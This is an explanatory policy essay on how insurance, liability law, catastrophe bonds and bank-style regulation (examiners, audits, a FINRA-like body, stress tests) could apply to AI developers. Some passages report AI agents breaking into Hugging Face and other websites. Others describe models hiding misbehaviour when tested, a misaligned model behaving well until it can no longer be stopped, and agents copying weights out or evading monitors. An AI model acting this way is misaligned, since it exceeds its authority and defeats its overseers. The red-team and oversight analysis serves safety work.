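The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). For example, a shop's general liability policy might pay if its AI-controlled robot injured a customer, even though the insurer never considered the robot when it set the premium. Because the premium doesn't reflect the robot's risk, silent cover can compensate the customer but gives nobody a reason to choose a safer robot.

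Insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and agents (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). This year Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which AIG and Chubb can now use, and it is considering others for agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. The largest broker, Marsh, says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

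Cyber insurance covers some AI losses, such as data breaches, system outages and fraud using a faked identity, but it usually excludes injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian news report. A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports. Some of these policies apply only to a named model used for a stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which, read strictly, could rule out almost every large language model.

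The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in a copyright case, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*.

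Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that its insurance may not be enough if people misuse its models or the models cause harm. It adds that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic can pay for smaller losses with its own cash, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion before the listing. Paying its own claims gives it a reason to be careful, but it also means no outside insurer checks its work.

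Insurance could also put pressure on executives. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would punish directors who ignored a warning, but it could also make directors prefer that staff not put warnings in writing.

### What the law makes developers pay

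In most American injury cases, the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both can be hard to prove when AI is involved. Even the developer may not know why a model gave a certain answer, and if a criminal used the model, a court may hold only the criminal responsible.

Product liability claims can be easier for victims to prove, because they may only need to show that the product was defective. Courts are still working out how this applies to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI go ahead, treating the company's app as a product for claims about its design. AI developers may also get less protection than websites do from a 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, because AI models help create the content.

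New EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. When a case is too complex for the victim to prove, courts can sometimes presume that the product was defective. But the rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses.

American courts also generally refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. If a faulty AI agent set off a market crash, most investors who lost money would probably get nothing from its developer. A bank that had bought the agent could sue under its contract, but software contracts often limit what the supplier owes to about a year's fees. A bank that paid $2 million a year for the agent and lost $300 million because of it might get back $2 million.

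Developers accept liability when customers insist on it. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to cover customers against copyright claims over its AI tools, and OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months, according to Trout and colleagues. Copyright shows how clear rules can make a developer pay. American law lets copyright owners claim up to $150,000 for each work without proving that they lost money. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, so it had good reason to settle for $1.5 billion rather than risk a trial. No similar rule sets the damages when an AI agent breaks into a computer system.

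### What can victims recover from a failed company?

A company can owe compensation it will never be able to pay. Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots harmed their children and contributed to suicides. The company had been valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that it was losing $8–9 million a month before the bankruptcy and blamed the losses on legal, computing and staff costs.

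Character.ai plans to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge still has to approve both sales. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral and the costs of the case are generally paid first. People with injury claims then share what is left with other ordinary creditors. If the first payments used $15 million of the $44.7 million and the remaining claims totalled $300 million, each of these creditors would get about ten cents for every dollar owed.

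Five families reached preliminary settlements with Character.AI and Google in January. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, the settlements were not final and the families had received no money, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*. Their best hope of payment is probably Google, because the bankruptcy doesn't automatically end claims against other companies.

In August 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money bought out Character.AI's investors. Two months later, Megan Garcia sued both companies over the death of her 14-year-old son. Compulsory insurance would have helped in such a case, because a liability policy's payments generally go to victims rather than to the company's other creditors.

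A leading developer could pay much more than Character.AI, but its victims would have to share the money with creditors who are owed far more. Suppose a developer had $100 billion left after a disaster and owed victims $100 billion and computing suppliers $400 billion. The victims would get only $20 billion, because bankruptcy law doesn't generally put injured people ahead of suppliers.

### How an AI risk bond would work

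Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem by setting the money aside in advance. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a version for harm from unpredictable AI behaviour, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a similar bond for larger disasters. The developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond and hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay investors interest for taking the risk. Investors would get their money back after a few years unless a defined disaster, called the trigger, occurred. In that case, some or all of the money would go to victims.

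If a $1 billion bond had a 2% chance of being triggered each year, investors would lose $20 million a year on average, so the fair interest would be $20 million a year more than safe assets earn. Cutting the chance to 1% would save the developer $10 million a year.

Investors usually want more than the fair rate. According to Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose 'Once Untouchable' Status* (2025), bonds covering American windstorms paid two to four times the expected loss in 2025. Wildfire bonds, whose risks are less well understood, paid six to eight times. AI Frontiers expects AI bonds to pay five to seven times the expected loss. At a 2% risk, the developer would pay $100–140 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $50–70 million each year.

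That incentive is small compared with the harm. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, cutting its yearly chance by one percentage point is worth $1 billion a year to society, and the developer would receive at most 7% of that. A bond covering the whole loss would be larger than the entire catastrophe bond market, which was worth $55 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb 'Black Swan' Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025). AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support only $350–500 million of cover at first.

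Choosing the trigger is harder. Jamaica had a $150 million bond that would pay out only if air pressure readings fell low enough. Hurricane Beryl destroyed large parts of the island in 2024, but the readings stayed too high and the bond paid nothing. In 2025, Hurricane Melissa triggered the full payment. An AI bond could pay out after a court ruling, which would be accurate but slow, or after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources without permission. It could also pay out when AI losses across the industry passed a set total, but then a careless developer could trigger a careful rival's bond. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it.

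Hurricane bonds can rely on data from weather agencies, which have no stake in the payout, but much of the evidence about an AI failure would be in the developer's own logs. The developer might want a payout to cover its legal bills, or it might want to protect its reputation by hiding the failure. An independent auditor would therefore need direct access to the logs.

Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own trigger, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. They expect investors to demand higher interest if the trigger is too narrow. Their own model suggests the opposite. In the model, investors think the chance of a payout is

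*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^((μ − τ)/*s*))

Here μ is the AI system's average impact, *s* measures how unpredictable the impact is, and τ is the level of harm that triggers the bond. If μ is 0, *s* is 1 and τ is −4, the chance of triggering the bond is 1.8%. Making the system more predictable, so that *s* falls to 0.8, cuts the chance to 0.7%. Moving the trigger to −5 instead has the same effect on the chance but doesn't make anyone safer. Investors would accept lower interest in both cases because they are less likely to lose their money. Victims have no say in the price, so a regulator would probably have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

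### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant site must now have about $500 million of private cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of the country's roughly 95 large reactors must all contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining harm.

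The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety, and Trout reports that serious safety incidents have become less than a tenth as common. Government inspectors worked on the same problems, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to insurers.

A similar pool for AI could require five developers to pay up to $20 billion each after a disaster, or $100 billion in total. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, expects an AI catastrophe to cause about that much direct damage. But a disaster that bad would also reduce the value of all five companies, so some might be unable to pay. Regulators could require each company to keep part of its $20 billion in cash or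 government bonds.

Trout would start with a voluntary mutual, an insurer owned jointly by the developers, and make cover compulsory only if that failed. Developers understand the technology better than any outside insurer, and no single member would control the mutual. But it would have only five or so large members, and they might agree on weak standards that suited them all, or on expensive ones that kept smaller rivals out. The nuclear pool works alongside a strict government regulator, and an AI pool would probably need one too.

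The liability cap is the most questionable part of the model. It made nuclear power insurable but left the public to bear the risk of the worst accidents. Removing the cap would not fully solve this. Japan puts no limit on what a nuclear operator owes, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion, and the government had to take control of the plant's owner to keep it from collapsing. A cap makes more sense for AI if it is high and developers lose its protection when they hide a known danger.

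### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system that could penalize developers before a disaster happens. Lawmakers would set a fine for each kind of violation, and whoever proved a violation would receive the fine as a bounty. Every developer would need insurance that guaranteed payment, so its insurer would have a strong reason to inspect it and to refuse cover to reckless developers.

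Suppose an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers causes $10 million of harm on average, and bounty hunters can prove one case in five. A $50 million fine would make the developer's expected cost per break-in equal the average harm. An engineer who found the evidence in the logs could collect the fine even if the victim never noticed the break-in. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases.

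Bounties this large could also encourage misconduct. An engineer might let an agent break the rules to collect the bounty for reporting it. To avoid being reported, a developer might keep fewer logs and let fewer employees see them. Lawmakers could require complete logs and fine developers for deleting them. A court must also be able to recognise the violation, so a rule could cover an agent that opens 14 accounts without permission, but not a model that is "misaligned".

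### Can insurers price a risk with no history?

All of these systems need someone to estimate how likely a disaster is, and nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Trout replies that every new risk starts without a history, and that nuclear insurers managed without one. In the 1970s, the insurers expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, or one every four years with 100 reactors running. Their estimate turned out to be far closer than that of a government report, which estimated one in 20,000 years of operation, or one every 200 years with the same number of reactors.

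AI systems are also much cheaper to test than reactors. An insurer could run an agent through 100,000 simulated tasks and count its serious errors before setting a price. But the developer may replace the model within months, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use.

Even crudely set insurance premiums could help. Trout points out that cyber insurers struggle to judge each customer's security but still make money, partly because a customer's size and industry predict losses fairly well. If premiums rose with the number of agents a developer ran, the developer would have a reason to expand more slowly. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one running the same number of agents, so neither could lower its premium by improving its safeguards. Cyber insurers can also correct their mistakes because they see many claims every year,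 whereas an insurer that underestimated the risk of an AI catastrophe might find out only when one happened.

### When every policy fails at once

Insurance normally works because only a few customers have losses in the same year. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $50 million each and 1% of customers have a loss, it pays $500 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and an update makes it fail everywhere, the insurer could owe $50 billion. Tomei and colleagues list these shared failures among the unsolved problems of AI insurance.

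If one failure leads to many claims at once, the insurer may go bankrupt, or survive and stop selling cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they limited terrorism cover or withdrew it. Banks often require this cover before they lend, so large construction projects stalled until the government stepped in. Catastrophe bonds work better for such failures, because each bond has its own money set aside to pay claims. But investors may demand high interest, since an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of their technology shares.

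Some disasters are too large for any of these arrangements. Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, while American property and liability insurers have roughly $1 trillion of capital. Compensation would be meaningless after a disaster that killed most people, and a developer that cared only about its finances would have no reason to insure against one.

The best reply is that insurers can price smaller failures that share causes with large ones. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages to ordinary AI cases when the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose one kind of failure usually causes $10 million of harm, but one time in 10,000 it causes $1 trillion, which nobody could pay. The risk of catastrophe then adds $100 million to the expected cost of each failure. If a developer had to pay $110 million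 for every ordinary failure, it would face the full expected cost, and its insurer would have enough cases to set a price.

This approach could be applied to failures that have already happened. In 2026, AI agents hacked into websites without authorisation, and the same weakness in a more capable model could let it attack a payment system. But the one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, and guessing one in 100,000 instead would cut the extra charge from $100 million to $10 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual loss, so lawmakers might have to set fines instead.

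The approach fails if no smaller disasters of the same kind come before a large one. A misaligned model that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would produce no claims before then, so its insurer might lower the premium every year as the model became more dangerous.

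## Which tools of financial regulation would work on AI developers?

Resident examiners and external auditors would probably work best on AI developers, because their job is to find out what a company knows about its own risks. Both now depend largely on promises that developers could withdraw. A self-regulatory organisation could write common safety rules and give rivals a legal way to slow down together, but it would have only about a dozen members, who might run it for their own benefit. Capital requirements would do the least, because money cannot undo a catastrophe.

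### Capital requirements

If a bank lends out $100 of its depositors' money and borrowers fail to repay $5, the bank can't repay its depositors in full. If the owners had put in $8 of the $100, they would lose the $5 and the depositors would lose nothing. International rules agreed in 1988 set the minimum this way:

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Under those rules, a $100 loan to an ordinary company has a risk weight of 100%, so the bank needs $8 of its owners' money. For a safer loan of the same size with a weight of 50%, such as a typical mortgage, the bank needs $4.

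Banks soon learned to game the weights. Before 2008, American rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a weight of 20%. A bank could sell $100 of mortgages, buy $100 of securities backed by similar mortgages, and cut its required capital from $4 to $1.60, even though it still relied on the same kind of homeowner to repay. Later rules let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. In 2013, regulators published the results of a test in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. The models differed so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from 8% to 12%. Regulators have since added a simpler minimum that ignores risk weights.

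Peter Chatwell, a former trader who now works on explainable AI, has proposed a similar rule for AI developers. Each developer would hold a reserve, with its size set by how capable its models were and how well outsiders could check them. In Chatwell's illustration, the reserve for a narrow system with mostly provable outputs is 1–3% of the revenue the system earns. It rises to 5–10% for a general model that has passed outside tests, and to 20–35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

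Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If all of it came from models in the top band, a 35% reserve would be $23.5 billion. That is about a tenth of the cash the company had after its listing, and just over 2% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. An ordinary bank rule limiting how much of a company's funding is borrowed would constrain Anthropic even less, because Anthropic has raised most of its money from shareholders.

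The reserve could still influence some decisions. If better safeguards cut Anthropic's reserve requirement from 20% of revenue to 10%, they would free up $6.7 billion. If the company could earn six percentage points more on that money than safe assets pay, it would gain about $400 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of safety work.

One critic objected that banks hold capital because their failures cause financial losses, whereas people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that these harms matter more than the financial ones, but replied that policymakers can control the financial cost and probably have no other way to apply pressure. The reserve would then work like a tax on dangerous models rather than a cushion against losses.

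A tax could be useful, but governments have other means of pressure. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5. The department lifted the controls after informal negotiations.

The tax would also depend on accurate measurements. Chatwell would combine formal proofs that outputs are correct with safety tests and attempts to make the model misbehave. A developer could game the proofs much as banks gamed risk weights. If a computer could verify 40 million of a model's 100 million answers, the developer could raise the verified share from 40% to 80% by having the model do another 200 million simple sums. And because the reserve depends on revenue, a model used only inside the company would require no reserve, even if it was helping to build its successor.

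### Examiners inside the company

A large bank's managers know its risks better than any outsider does, and they may prefer to keep bad news to themselves. American regulators therefore station teams of examiners at the largest banks. The examiners can demand any record, question staff and tell the bank to fix the problems they find. If the bank refuses, the regulator can fine it or remove its managers.

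Anthropic itself compared outside evaluators to bank examiners on 15 October 2026, when it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were working inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals.

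Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks those redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs the company's approval to publish.

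In September, Sam Altman promised OpenAI's outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, but on narrower terms. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to study whether models might secretly work against OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

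Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly may stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

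Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Bank examiners routinely check whether a bank follows its own policies.

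| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Any record they ask for | Most of what a risk employee sees | What each agreement allows |
| Who pays them | The regulator, often from fees on banks | METR, from donations | METR takes no payment; the others' terms may differ |
| Can they order changes? | Yes, through the regulator | No | No |
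| What they can publish | Reports stay secret, but most formal orders are public | Their findings, with some redactions | Varies; OpenAI can request redactions |

METR has more freedom to publish than any bank examiner. Regulators keep examination reports secret partly because a bad one could start a bank run. An AI developer has no depositors who might panic, so publication is safer. Publication can also put pressure on a company that nobody can order to change.

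METR has already published unwelcome findings about Anthropic. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Even if an evaluator complains about redactions, they could still make a company look safer than it is, because readers cannot weigh evidence they haven't seen.

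Supervisors also have to get firms to fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. They had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to improve its risk management, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it. Some staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

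These supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks. If METR found a serious danger, it could warn Anthropic and the public, but Anthropic would decide what to do. A law could require developers to answer a serious finding within, say, ten days, and let a government agency stop a release if the answer was inadequate.

Evaluators would also need far more people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get rotating teams of examiners, and that six people would struggle just to read a leading developer's internal documents. An investigation of OpenAI last summer had the same problem. Three outside researchers went in to find out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They had six days on site and relied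 heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, though the agents' judgement was much worse than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. In August, METR reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, enough to pay about 71 such engineers for one year. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Refusing payment protects METR from the conflict of interest that corrupted credit ratings, but its donors can stop giving, whereas a bank regulator can charge every bank a fee.

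METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests what examiners should try to measure. They would study incidents inside the company, examine whether training hides evidence of worse misbehaviour, test whether the company's agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the development of new models.

### External audit and the White House accord

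Shareholders can't check a company's accounts themselves, so American law has long required listed companies to hire an independent auditor to do it. The auditor checks a sample of transactions and tests the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment.

Auditing failed at Enron, an energy company that hid debts in partnerships it had set up. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, so it risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron's managers. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed in 2002.

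That year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Independent directors, rather than executives, now choose a listed company's auditor, and the auditor cannot sell most kinds of consulting to the same company. The act also created a board to inspect auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, but auditors still seem to need inspection.

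AI developers have now promised audits too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will set up internal controls over its models, assign a team to make sure the controls work, have an external auditor assess them, and form an independent board committee to oversee everything. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

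CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. An auditor hired in December may therefore have no minimum standards to check against for its first month.

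The wording of the accord is a bigger problem. The auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*), so it could approve monitoring that reviews only one in 100 of the agents' actions if that is all the developer meant it to review. Financial audits have a similar limit. They check whether accounts follow the rules rather than whether the business is safe, which is why KPMG could approve Silicon Valley Bank's accounts 14 days before the bank failed.

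The accord also leaves out much of what Congress added after Enron. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models. Its four layers include no inspectors to check the auditors. Conflicts of interest like Andersen's are already possible. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Since December 2025, Accenture has had a business group with Anthropic that helps large companies use Claude, so a harsh report from Faculty could hurt its parent company's sales.

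Crowell & Moring writes that Illinois requires safety audits and that California is setting up a process to validate AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

An AI audit would be most useful if the developer made a testable claim, for instance that its monitoring catches 95% of its agents' unauthorised actions. The auditor could secretly stage 1,000 such actions and count how many the monitoring caught. METR's test at Anthropic in March was a small exercise of this kind. In October METR reported another, in which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. The method can miss any trick the auditor doesn't think of.

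### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

In the 1930s the US government lacked the staff to oversee thousands of stockbrokers, so Congress let them regulate themselves under the supervision of the SEC. The brokers' self-regulatory body today, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them from the industry. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

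In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an April article on the legal site Lawfare, Thomas (2026) proposed that Congress set up a similar body for AI. Every leading developer would have to join, so none would lose customers by following safety rules that its rivals ignored. The body could also change its rules quickly. At FINRA, minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

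Thomas added details in July. Members would be companies with a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. Models would have to pass safety tests before a company used them internally or released them. A new agency, built around the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would supervise the organisation. If the organisation failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write one itself.

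The main danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Thomas's April plan gave every member a seat on the board and relied on fees from the developers. In the July plan, members elect a limited number of industry directors, and independent directors outnumber them by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat needs a majority of each group, which keeps out candidates the industry doesn't respect but may also keep out those it fears.

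FINRA has 12 public directors and ten from the industry. If the ten vote together, they need only two public directors to win. Voting together is a bigger concern for AI because a dozen developers could easily agree on a weak rule that suited them all, whereas 3,000 brokers have many conflicting interests. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are also much easier for a supervisor to watch.

The July plan would raise money from companies that sell computing, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If the organisation employed 300 engineers at $1 million a year each and customers spent $500 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of 0.06% would cover the engineers' pay. Thomas hopes this would reduce any single developer's influence over the budget. But Google both sells computing and develops AI, and other large cloud companies own stakes in developers, so many of the companies paying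 would still have a financial interest in AI development.

The brokers' regulator has a mixed record. In 1994, economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding certain prices, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the brokers' own organisation, had failed to stop this, and the SEC later made it put more outsiders on its board. FINRA and its predecessor also inspected Bernie Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite receiving detailed warnings, so self-regulation was not solely to blame.

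The idea had powerful supporters by the summer. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for an industry-funded standards body (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator*). Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version in which the body would answer to the SEC. The SEC has long worked with self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical skills and security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. In September the White House chose the voluntary accord instead.

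The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that one private body should not write the standards, inspect companies, settle disputes and punish offenders. Courts may partly agree. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts treated AI the same way, a private AI regulator might have to wait for the government's approval before suspending a dangerous model for a long period. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by giving the agency that supervises the regulator emergency powers to act within hours.

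### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

A law creating such a body could also settle whether rivals may agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide, and argue that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

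The antitrust objection applies to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down alone, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports. This makes antitrust law an obstacle where cooperation is most useful, since a developer that pauses alone may lose customers.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case. They must show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea is weak evidence of one. OpenAI also released a new model in November, so it is hard to argue that development has stopped. But good intentions would not protect the companies if a court found an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was legal because it protected public safety.

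Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may make company lawyers more cautious. Crowell & Moring warns that the accord could raise similar concerns, because its signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards.

FINRA's members can agree on standards of conduct without breaking antitrust law because Congress set up the system and the SEC supervises it. Thomas would give AI developers a similar exception for safety. Until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows some voluntary agreements between companies, to protect an early version of the organisation. The exception would have to be narrow, because developers might reasonably agree to delay any model that failed a test for biological weapons, but they should not be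 able to agree on prices.

### Stress tests and wind-down plans

In early 2009, nobody knew which American banks could survive a deeper recession, so investors distrusted them all. The Federal Reserve estimated how much 19 of the largest banks would lose in such a recession and found that ten needed a total of $75 billion more capital. Publishing the results helped restore confidence, because investors could see which banks were short of capital and by how much.

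A stress test can only reveal weaknesses to the risks its designers include. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario combined a recession with very low interest rates, whereas Silicon Valley Bank failed because rates rose. The bank would not have taken that year's test anyway. INSEAD Knowledge notes that it was below the size threshold for the strictest scrutiny, and argues that a small company's AI could be just as dangerous as a large company's in a sensitive setting.

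In 2023, the same article suggested mandatory stress tests for the largest technology companies. A test for an AI developer could assume that a misaligned model is already running 10,000 agents inside the company. Testers would have some agents try to copy the model to an outside server or weaken its successor's training. They would measure how long staff took to notice, how much damage the agents did before then, and whether staff could shut them all down. METR's proposal to test whether agents could get away with serious harm covers much of this.

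The hardest part would be setting a pass mark. If monitoring misses 10% of harmful actions, an attack that requires five such actions could escape notice once in 100,000 attempts if the misses are independent, or once in ten if they all share a cause. Testers would therefore have to run whole attacks rather than count how many separate actions are caught. They would also need new scenarios every time, because a developer that knows the test can train its staff and models to pass it.

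Banks also have to plan for their own failure. Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to explain how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. Writing a credible plan has proved difficult. In 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks. When Credit Suisse came close to collapse in 2023, Swiss authorities arranged a sale to UBS instead of using the plan they had prepared.

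An AI developer's plan would have to address different problems. If the company ran out of money, customers might need months to test a replacement for the model that runs their payments or cyber defences. The model's weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, so creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. Someone would also have to protect the weights from theft once the company could no longer pay its security staff.

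INSEAD Knowledge includes contingency plans among the standards that technology companies should meet. In a related 2023 proposal, Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted developers to plan how they would restrict a dangerous model's users, limit what it can do or withdraw it completely.

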